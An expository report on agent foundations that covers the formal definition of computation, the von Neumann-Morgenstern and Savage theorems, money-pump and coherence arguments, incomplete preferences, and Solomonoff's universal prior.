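# Which concepts of agency and rational choice can be formally defined

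## How computation received a formal definition

Agent foundations is the study, mostly through mathematics and philosophy, of what agents are and how they should reason and choose. It grew out of AI safety research, though many of its questions are older and belong to logic, probability theory and decision theory. Informally, an agent is a system that takes in observations and acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or a person looking for work. The field's central question is whether an exact definition, one from which theorems follow, can replace this informal one.

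Some of the vocabulary is already exact. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability π(a | h) to each action a that a system could take next, given the history h of everything it has observed and done so far. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it has a policy. So does a stone, which does nothing, whatever happens to it. Having a policy is therefore not enough to make something an agent, and the definition also depends on the words "in pursuit of a goal". Many researchers hope to make those words as precise as logicians made the word "calculation" in 1936. Researchers disagree about whether agency resembles calculation closely enough for this, but calculation provides one example of a successful definition.

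### Why logicians needed a definition

For a long time nobody had a formal definition of calculation, because nobody needed one. To show that a problem could be solved by a method, one could write the method down, and others would recognise it as a method. A definition became necessary when mathematicians faced a problem that might have no such method. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), which is to find a general procedure that determines, for any formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is provable. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". A proof that no such procedure exists must rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, which requires a definition of a procedure.

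Logicians informally called a function "effectively calculable" if its values could be found by an effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it produces the result in finitely many steps if followed without error; a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity. The truth-table test in propositional logic, which checks every combination of true and false line by line, meets all four conditions. But the condition about insight is no more precise than the notion it is meant to explain.

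By 1935 Alonzo Church, at Princeton, had two candidates for an exact definition of effective calculability. One came from his lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which the basic operation is substitution. The number 2, for example, is the expression that turns a function f and an argument x into f(f(x)). A function on numbers is lambda-definable if there is an expression for it that, when applied to the numeral for any n, becomes the numeral for the function's value at n after repeated substitution. The other candidate was the class of recursive functions, due to Jacques Herbrand and Kurt Gödel, whose values follow from a set of equations. For example, the equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 define addition. Logicians had already shown that the two classes coincide, and in 1936 Church proposed in print to identify effective calculability with them. In footnotes that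 *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020) reproduces, Church wrote that Gödel had asked him in conversation how effective calculability relates to recursiveness, and that he had independently raised the same question about lambda-definability.

According to a letter that Church wrote in November 1935, Gödel regarded the proposal about lambda-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Kennedy (2021), in *Semantic content, the Incompleteness Theorems, and Gödel’s reception of Turing’s model*, describes a regress in the approaches of the time. The first idea at Princeton was to explain calculability as calculability within a logic, meaning that the logic proves the function's right value for every argument. This explanation works only if the rules of the logic are themselves effective, and explaining their effectiveness requires another logic with effective rules, and so on. *Means-fit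 effectivity* (2020) quotes a logic textbook that encounters the same circularity more directly. If the calculation of F(a) is written as a list that starts with a and ends with F(a), some rule has to produce each line from the earlier ones and some test has to show when the list is complete, and both the rule and the test must already be calculable.

### A person with squared paper

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked what a person does when calculating, without first choosing a logic. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and many thousands of people held the job. Turing removed the inessential parts of their activity one at a time.

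A child's arithmetic book has squares in two dimensions, but no calculation depends on the second, so the paper can be replaced by a single strip of squares, a tape. The stock of symbols is finite, because in an infinite stock some symbols would differ too little for anyone to tell them apart. Anyone who wants more symbols can write sequences of the ones available. A person calculating can also take in only a limited number of squares at a time. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; one has to compare them figure by figure, in a series of small steps.

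Turing assumed that the number of "states of mind" is also finite, for much the same reason as the number of symbols. This assumption seems more doubtful, but he offered a way to avoid it. A person could still complete the calculation if they stopped after every step and forgot everything, as long as they left a note each time explaining how to do the next step and write the next note. The note, a finite string of symbols, would replace the state of mind.

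The remaining steps are so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In one step, the person can change one symbol on a square in view or shift attention to a square within a fixed distance of those in view. The person's state of mind may also change. The present state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

A very simple device can do the same. A Turing machine has a tape, a finite list of states and a table of instructions, and it scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table gives what to print or erase, whether to move one square to the left or right, and which state comes next. The first example in the paper produces the sequence 010101… for ever, starting in state A (the letters here are simplified) on a blank tape:

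| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | print 0, move right | B |
| B | blank | move right | C |
| C | blank | print 1, move right | D |
| D | blank | move right | A |

The machine prints 0 on the first square, skips the second, prints 1 on the third, skips the fourth, and returns to state A on the fifth. The skipped squares leave room for rough notes, which this machine doesn't use. One state is enough if the table allows several actions in a row: on a blank, print 0; on a 0, move two squares right and print 1; on a 1, move two squares right and print 0. The tape then records how far the sequence has got, replacing the state just as the note replaced the state of mind.

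Since a table is a finite text, one can also code it as a whole number. Turing's code for the four-state table above is a 47-digit number that begins 3133253117. A machine can therefore work on the descriptions of other machines. Turing gave the full table of a universal machine, which computes the same sequence as any machine whose description is on its tape.

### What no machine can decide

The definition made it possible to prove that no program can solve certain problems. The best known of these is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose that a program H solves it. Then one can write a program q that takes a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when it runs on its own text. q loops forever if p would stop, and stops otherwise. When q runs on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does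 not stop. This is a contradiction, so q cannot exist. Since q consists of H and a few trivial instructions, H cannot exist either.

In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) found that the halting problem does not appear in Turing's paper. Textbooks commonly credit the paper with proving the problem undecidable, as Joel David Hamkins himself did in a 2021 book. But Turing designed his machines to run forever, and the paper never uses the word "halt". Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that whether a machine ever prints a given symbol is undecidable, and this problem translates easily into the halting problem and back.

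Turing started from machines that write infinitely many digits, which he called "circle-free". If a machine could identify these, one could build a machine M that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and tests whether each is the code of a circle-free machine. When M finds the r-th such code, it runs the corresponding machine as far as its r-th digit and copies that digit. Each of these tasks ends, so M writes infinitely many digits and is circle-free. But at some point M reaches its own code. To find its own r-th digit, it must run itself up to that digit, which brings it back to the same instruction, so it never writes the digit. M is therefore not circle-free, which is a contradiction, so the supposed test cannot exist. From this Turing derived that no machine can decide whether any given machine ever prints 0. He then constructed, for every machine, a logical formula that is provable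 exactly when the machine at some time prints 0. A solution of the Entscheidungsproblem would decide which machines print 0, so there is none. Church had reached the same conclusion a few months earlier.

These are all theorems about Turing machines. Turing pointed out in the course of the proof that getting from "no Turing machine can do it" to "no method can do it" requires a further claim.

### Why logicians accepted the definition

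The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a mechanical procedure can calculate exactly what a Turing machine can compute. It is easy to see that a mechanical procedure can calculate anything a Turing machine can, because a machine's table is itself a set of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight. The converse, that a Turing machine can compute anything a mechanical procedure can calculate, needs support.

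Kleene's 1952 survey collected the evidence for the Church–Turing thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Every effectively calculable function that had been examined was computable by a Turing machine. Every known method of making new calculable functions from old ones had a counterpart in the construction of machines. Every attempt to define effective calculability exactly picked out the same class of functions. The proofs that these definitions agree show how one system can simulate another. In an appendix added in August 1936, Turing described a machine that carries out the substitutions of the lambda calculus and outlined, conversely, how a lambda expression can reproduce a machine's steps from one configuration to the next. Emil Post's systems, Markov algorithms and register machines later proved equivalent too. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is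 Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, still base the case for the thesis on the equal power of all known general models of computation.

The agreement between the formalisms is evidence that they capture the notion of computation because they look so different from one another. If each had captured only part of the notion, or had added something foreign to it, we would expect the parts and the additions to differ. This inference could be wrong, since people with the same training can overlook the same thing. The Princeton logicians knew that their systems agreed, but, as Kennedy puts it, they "lacked a grounding example". Turing's analysis supplied the missing connection between the formalism and what a person at a desk can do. Gödel later wrote that only Turing's paper had completely convinced him, and Church acknowledged in a review that Turing machines make the identification with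 the ordinary notion of computation immediately evident. Logicians thus had two reasons to accept the thesis, the agreement of separate definitions and a direct argument for one of them, though it is hard to say how persuasive either would have been alone.

The thesis equates a formal concept with an informal one, so it is not an ordinary theorem. Church presented it as a definition. Post objected that calling it a definition hides a "working hypothesis" and blinds people to the need to keep verifying it. Turing said that all possible arguments for it are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". In 1954 he described a closely related claim as something between a theorem and a definition, and said propaganda suited it better than proof.

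Other logicians have nevertheless tried to prove Church's thesis. Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's analysis of a person computing by hand into axioms. In 2008, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published what they described as a proof. They started from postulates for step-by-step algorithms, including one that each step examines and changes only a bounded part of the algorithm's state. These postulates still allow an algorithm whose basic operations include an uncomputable one, so a further axiom limits what is available at the start. According to *Means-fit effectivity*, the thesis then follows in its core setting. Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that a computation is a special kind of deduction. If first-order logic can express every mathematical argument, then by Gödel's completeness theorem every computation has a proof in that logic, and a Turing machine can find all such proofs. In 1980,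 Robin Gandy defended a stronger claim, that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing this with the original thesis, which concerns only people who work by rote.

These derivations still need an intuitive step, now in their premises, because no formal derivation can begin from an informal word. Someone who doubts the thesis will now doubt that the axioms cover every effective method, or that first-order logic can express every argument. The derivations are still useful, because a premise such as "each step changes only a bounded part of the state" is easier to judge than the whole thesis.

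### Absolute and relative definitions

In a 1946 lecture at Princeton, which Kennedy quotes, Gödel said he thought Turing's concept was so important because it had provided "an absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", meaning one that does not depend on the formalism chosen. He gave provability and definability as examples of notions whose definitions are relative to a formal system or frame.

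Provability is always relative to a particular formal system. Someone who trusts a formal system for arithmetic has equally good reason to trust the statement that the system is consistent. Yet by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system does not prove that statement if it is consistent. One can add the statement as an axiom, but the same reasoning applies to the enlarged system, and to the next, so none of these systems proves everything that a mathematician could come to accept as proved. Definability is similarly relative to a language. Any given language for set theory has too few expressions to define all the ordinals, the numbers that continue the counting sequence past the finite ones, so there is a least ordinal that it does not define. The description "the least ordinal that this language does not define" does define that ordinal, but the description belongs to a richer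 language.

Gödel thought that the negative results excluded only certain ways of defining these notions, and he hoped to repeat Turing's success. For definability he had two precise candidates. The constructible sets are built in stages, each adding the sets that first-order formulas define over the previous stage. The hereditarily ordinal-definable sets are, roughly, those that can be defined using only ordinals, and whose members, members of members, and so on can be defined in the same way. Set theorists use both, but the two need not coincide. Kennedy, Menachem Magidor and Jouko Väänänen later replaced first-order logic in the construction with other logics. A variety of logics give the constructible sets again, second-order logic gives the hereditarily ordinal-definable sets, and some logics give neither. Independence from the formalism can evidently come in degrees, and this early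 attempt to extend Turing's success to another notion produced two definitions instead of one.

Even the formal definition of computability involves some choices. Turing defined a computable real number as one whose digits a machine can write down in order. Hamkins and Nenu point out that, under this definition, no single program can produce the digits of the sum from every pair of such machines, a problem Turing himself noticed soon afterwards. If the two numbers begin 0.222… and 0.777…, their sum may be just below 1 or just above it, and a program cannot safely write even the first digit until a later pair of digits settles whether there is a carry. The definition in use today avoids this problem by using rational approximations of known accuracy. Both definitions pick out exactly the same numbers, but the choice between them affects what can be computed from those numbers.

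### Four tests for a definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one "explication", and in 1950 he set four conditions for it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses; exact; fruitful, which in mathematics means that it leads to theorems; and as simple as the other conditions allow. The new concept may still correct the old one. For example, the zoologist's concept of a fish excludes whales, which people once counted as fish.

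*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) calls the Church-Turing thesis a "rare and unusually successful case" of explication, and contrasts it with the related case of feasible computation, meaning calculation that one could carry out in practice. The usual proposal is that a problem is feasible if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A method that takes n^100 steps on an input of length n is feasible by this definition, although an input of length ten would require 10^100 steps. The paper concludes that formalising feasibility often sharpens one use of an ambiguous notion at the expense of others.

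We can draw four tests for a successful definition from this history. The tests are original to this report, though much of their material comes from Carnap and Gödel.

1. Independent attempts agree. Church and Turing started from different ideas, Turing without knowledge of Church's proposal, and they arrived at the same class of functions.
2. Clear cases come out right. Every function that people knew how to calculate turned out to be computable, and a person can follow any machine's table by rote.
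3. Arbitrary choices do not matter. A different stock of symbols or a different formalism leaves the class of computable functions as it was.
4. Useful theorems follow. The universal machine and the unsolvability of the Entscheidungsproblem are examples, and nobody could have proved the second without a definition.

The list leaves out Carnap's criterion of exactness because a proposal must be exact to be a candidate, and his criterion of simplicity because he gave it the least weight. A definition can pass some of the tests and fail others. The definition of feasible computation gives the same results across ordinary types of machine, and many theorems rest on it, but it doesn't fit all the clear cases.

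Each definition must be recorded with its idealisations, the ways it deliberately departs from anything real. The person in Turing's analysis never gets bored, dies or runs out of paper. The truth-table test counts as an effective method even though the table for a formula with 300 basic statements has 2^300 rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Other idealisations would have given other results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that does each step in half the time of the step before, and so completes infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first. It writes 0 on a chosen square, runs a copy of any given Turing machine, and changes the 0 to 1 if the copy halts. When the time is up, the square holds the answer to the halting problem for that machine. The definition of a policy is also idealised, since a policy fixes a response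 to every possible history, and a system that receives one of two observations at each step has 2^300 possible observation sequences after 300 steps.

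## Preference and expected utility

If an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, an exact definition of agency needs an exact notion of a goal. Economists describe a goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. We can't observe these numbers directly, but in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived them from preferences.

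### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Let Ω be a finite set of outcomes. A lottery L gives each outcome ω a probability L(ω), and the probabilities add up to 1. The mixture pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery in which the agent faces L with probability p and M otherwise. L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M. If L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M; if both hold, it is indifferent. The theorem has four axioms:

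- Completeness: for all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: if L ≻ M and 0 < p < 1, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not change which side is better.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. A large enough chance of the best option beats the middle one, and a small enough chance does not.

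Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The agent only has to choose as if it had calculated these sums.

Suppose someone likes a holiday by the sea best, a holiday at home least, and a holiday in the mountains somewhere in between. Let u(sea) = 1 and u(home) = 0, and compare the mountains with a gamble that gives the sea with probability p and home otherwise. By continuity, there is some p, say 0.6, at which the person is indifferent, and this is the utility of the mountains. By independence, we can replace the mountains with that gamble in any lottery, so every lottery over the three holidays reduces to a gamble between the sea and home. For example, an even chance of the mountains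 or home is equivalent to a 0.3 chance of the sea and home otherwise. The person prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of the sea, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. With 50 for the sea and 10 for home, the mountains would get 34, and every comparison would come out the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the general rule that u is unique up to replacement by au + b, where a > 0. In this respect utility is like temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It makes no sense to call the sea twice as good as the mountains, or to compare one person's utilities with another's. But the difference in utility between home and the mountains is one and a half times the difference between the mountains and the sea on either utility scale.

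Continuity excludes preferences such as never accepting any risk to a life, however small, for any amount of money. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the four axioms, calls such preferences lexicographic.

Independence is harder to defend as a description of how people choose. In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between one million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of five million in the second. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 0.11u(1 million) is greater than 0.1u(5 million), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function on amounts of money fits both choices.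 Defenders of the axiom usually answer that it concerns how an ideal agent would choose.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a lottery as given. This fits roulette, where the probabilities are known, better than it fits most decisions. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He replaced lotteries with acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette in the state where the egg is good and no omelette in the state where it is rotten. Throwing it away yields a five-egg omelette in both states.

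Savage showed how to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences among bets. If an agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it is sunny, it considers rain more likely. When the agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, a single probability distribution represents all such comparisons. The axioms also yield a utility function, again unique up to scale and zero point, and the agent prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

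Strictly applied, the theory requires the agent to list every state of the whole world and choose one plan for its entire life. Savage considered this absurd even for planning a picnic. In practice, people reason about a "small world", a simplified description that leaves out most distinctions. But an outcome in a small world, such as owning a convertible, is a gamble in a larger one, because its value depends on things such as the weather and the roads.

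This can distort the probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely, but values every prize on offer twice as much in a dry one. If we describe the outcome only as having the prize, Savage's method assigns a probability of 2/3 to a dry summer, and the agent's choices can still satisfy every axiom. Savage knew that the probabilities in a small world and a larger one can differ. He thought that choosing a good small world might be a matter of judgement and experience for which nobody could state complete rules.

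### Money pumps

The usual argument that an agent should satisfy the axioms, or eventually will, is that it would otherwise lose things it values. The simplest example is the money pump. An agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C in return for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts every time and ends up with A again and 3 dollars fewer, and the trader can start over. Levine suggests that competition may select against agents with such preferences.

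Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a small theorem of this kind in a reply to Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose also that no sequence of moves leading back to the start costs the agent money overall. Then if the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, someone would have to pay it to move from 3 back to 1. Otherwise the three moves would form a money pump.

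The theorem excludes only cycles of strict preference, while the transitivity axiom also requires indifference to be transitive. A person may be unable to taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. In a long row of cups, each with one more grain than the one before, they would be indifferent between neighbours yet might clearly prefer the first cup to the last. These preferences contain no strict cycle, but no utility function can represent them.

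Many AI safety researchers have made a broader claim, which Thornley interprets as saying that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on Arbital, describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems that people usually cite for the claim and found that none of them establishes it.

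| Result | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | The four axioms | Preferences fit an expected utility |
| Savage | Axioms on preferences among acts | Preferences fit an expected utility, with probabilities derived from them |
| Cox's theorem | Axioms on degrees of belief | Beliefs behave like probabilities |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | Beliefs that break the laws of probability expose it to bets that together lose for certain |
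| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy that no other dominates maximises expected utility for some probabilities |

The first three results do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness. Several readers objected to Thornley's title because these are obviously theorems about coherence. Shah also found the definition of a coherence theorem odd, but he agreed that no theorem fits it. Whether an agent needs complete preferences to avoid losses is a more substantial question.

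### Options that an agent cannot compare

*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Completeness requires that an agent with no strict preference between two options be indifferent between them. Thornley shows that an agent can lack a strict preference without being indifferent, even though it always does something when faced with two options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it. But someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have a preferential gap, meaning that they have no preference and still have none when we add a dollar to the egg.

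An agent can care about several things and have no gaps in its preferences. A shopper in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), for example, is indifferent between a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, and can rank every other basket too. When an agent does have gaps, forced choices do not reveal them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects to the usual data for aligning AI systems because the people who compare two answers must choose one and cannot report that the two are incomparable.

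A gap in an agent's preferences seems to expose it to loss. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A−. Its preferences permit each swap, but after both it has lost a dollar.

But the agent's preferences did not require it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it previously turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album.

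This policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and plans ahead. Such an agent gives up A for a later choice between two options only if at least one of them is no worse than A. Suppose the policy forbids one option because it is worse than A. The agent must then take the other, which would go against its preferences only if it were worse than the forbidden option. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than A, and the agent would have kept A.

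The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, rejects such policies. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has, so an egg it turned down earlier should not affect what it chooses now. Thornley answers that even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the prediction about advanced AI does not follow. The prediction requires that such systems will in fact ignore options they turned down, and Thornley sees little reason to expect this of a system that does better by remembering them.

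John Wentworth and David Lorell made a different argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto any change. In their example, John and David share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, and David prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. They have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and later swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza, although both prefer pepperoni. They would do better with a contract under which John sometimes allows swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David sometimes allows swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the probabilities of allowing each swap so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. The contract completes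 their joint preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them.

In a reply to the post, Thornley blamed the loss on the committee's short-sightedness. An agent that foresees both swaps can make them together, because both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and it can keep the gaps in its preferences everywhere else. Wentworth replied that agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, so even an agent that plans carefully may not know, when offered anchovy, whether an offer of pepperoni will follow.

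Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) partly answers this. Petersen's rule makes the agent compare whole plans, including what it will do after each chance event, and use its earlier options to break ties. He proved that an agent with gaps in its preferences that follows the rule and reasons backwards from the end never chooses a plan that another available plan strictly dominates, even under uncertainty. He also considered the worry that such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Once a mule that cannot compare hay with water starts walking towards one of them, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not mean that it preferred that one from the start. If options appear that the agent had never considered, some of its gaps may close in practice, but Petersen proved that others always remain.

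So an agent that plans and remembers can avoid losses without complete preferences. The argument from contracts is stronger when a designer or a training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent in advance, but even then it depends on which trades are likely. In Thornley's example, an agent must choose between A and B. It is equally likely that choosing B would lead to a better version of A or that choosing A would lead to a better version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses a sure improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so filling the gap in its preferences between A and B gains nothing. Thornley also concedes that an agent may have no reason to preserve its gaps, because filling one need not lead to any choice that it now considers worse. This weakens his position because he hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that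 accept being shut down.

The theory can remain precise without the completeness axiom. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau removed the axiom from a system that combines known and unknown probabilities, and obtained a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The agent prefers one option to another only if every expected utility in the set ranks it higher. In Nau's basic result, the utility of an outcome may depend on the state, as the value of a prize may depend on the weather. Ruling this out requires a stronger axiom.

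### Every policy maximises some utility function

Even if an advanced AI system maximised expected utility, we might not be able to predict what it would do. One reason is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose paper Riley Harris summarises, rejects the claim that we could predict the system's behaviour. He also rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation and that avoiding it means maximising expected utility.

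If outcomes are complete histories of observations and actions, every policy π maximises expected utility for some utility function. Let u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is one that π could have taken at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π always gets 1, and no policy can get more. For example, a stone maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which it does nothing. The agent in the money pump maximises a function that gives 1 to the history in which it pays 3 dollars and ends up with A.

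The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows outcomes to be whole histories, and Levine gives complete trajectories as an example. The axioms still constrain an agent's possible preferences among lotteries over histories, but its behaviour cannot reveal a violation, because inconsistency requires at least two choices between the same options. An agent that chooses A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday has chosen between different histories, so the two choices cannot conflict. Shah raised this objection in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* and concluded that a case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals.

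The theory can rule out some patterns of choice if some different histories count as the same outcome. Suppose that only the item an agent ends up with matters, and that the agent chooses once from every pair of items. With three items there are eight possible patterns of choice. Six correspond to a ranking, and the other two are cycles that no utility function fits. If the agent chose at random from every pair among ten items, the chance that its choices would fit some ranking is about one in ten million, so finding that they do would tell us a great deal about the agent. If every history counts as a separate outcome, some utility function fits any pattern, so finding a fit tells us nothing about the agent.

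Any restriction on which outcomes count as different has to come from outside the theory. Researchers who test a system against the axioms first choose a list of outcomes, as *Sparks of Rationality* does, and a poor list can make sensible choices look inconsistent. Someone who makes both of Allais's choices may say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing. If we count these as two different outcomes, a utility function fits both choices. This may well be a reasonable description of what the person cares about, but if we allow every such redescription, nobody can violate the axioms.

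### Several meanings of coherence

Wentworth writes in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) that there is much confusion about what coherence means for agents. Researchers have used the word for at least five properties of an agent: its strict preferences contain no cycles, its preferences can be represented by an expected utility, its beliefs obey the laws of probability, its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and it never chooses a dominated plan even when its preferences permit it.

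These properties can occur separately. The coffee drinker has no cycles of strict preference but also lacks a utility function. If the egg's owner makes both swaps, they suffer a loss that their preferences did not require. Petersen's planner avoids such losses without fitting an expected utility function. Someone with cyclic preferences can still have coherent probabilities. Nobody has yet fully worked out which of the properties imply which others, or which become more common as systems become more capable. An argument that establishes one property and relies on another is therefore incomplete.

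Preference has an exact theory once someone has fixed the outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, arrived at expected utility from different starting points, but their axioms overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the definition than the agreement between Church and Turing was for theirs. The choice of utility scale and zero point makes no difference, like Turing's choice of symbols, but the choice of outcomes does, and the theory gives no rule for choosing them. Under a different list of outcomes, the victim of a money pump can become an agent that gets exactly what it wants.

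## Learning and intelligence with unlimited computation

Savage's axioms require an agent to have probabilities, but hardly restrict which probabilities it starts with. An agent that is certain the sun will not rise tomorrow can satisfy all the axioms. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed starting probabilities for predicting any sequence of data. He treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and gave shorter programs more weight.

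### A prior over all programs

Take a universal Turing machine U that reads its program bit by bit and prints its output symbol by symbol, without going back to change either. Now choose each bit of the program by flipping a coin. The coin produces any particular program p with probability 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the output of U begins with x:

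M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The sum runs over all programs p that make U print x, possibly followed by more symbols. Each p ends at the last bit that U reads before it finishes printing x. If we flipped coins for the output itself, a million zeros would be as improbable as any other string of a million digits. But a short program can print a million zeros, so M gives them a far higher probability.

After the data x, the predicted probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb)/M(x). This amounts to discarding every program that got a symbol of x wrong, then taking the fraction of the remaining programs' original weight that belongs to those that output b next.

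Suppose only two programs matter. One has 10 bits and prints 01 over and over; the other has 15 bits and prints 01 fifty times, then zeros forever. The shorter program starts with 2^5 = 32 times the weight of the longer one. The two agree on the first 101 digits, so seeing these digits does not change the ratio. For the 102nd digit, the shorter program prints 1 and the longer one prints 0, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If the digit is 0, the shorter program's weight falls to zero, and all later predictions come from the longer program.

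A program can also use some of the coin flips as a source of chance, so the hypotheses include "a coin that lands heads 70% of the time". This suggests a second definition, which adds up the probabilities that all the sources ν give to x, weighting each by 2^−K(ν). Here K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program for ν. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the two definitions are not necessarily equal but are equivalent, meaning that each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

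### How fast the predictions improve

Suppose a deterministic program generates the data, and the predictor always chooses the symbol, 0 or 1, that has more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight is at most 1 at the start and can never fall below the weight of the correct program, 2^−K. The predictor therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

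*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states Solomonoff's guarantee for sources that involve chance in terms of squared errors. The squared error at each step is the sum, over all possible next symbols, of the squared difference between the probabilities that M and the true source μ give to that symbol. The expected total over all steps is at most K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ). If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the expected total is at most 69.3. When the data are binary, a prediction that is wrong by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to the total, so we should expect fewer than 3,500 predictions to be wrong by that much or more in an infinite sequence.

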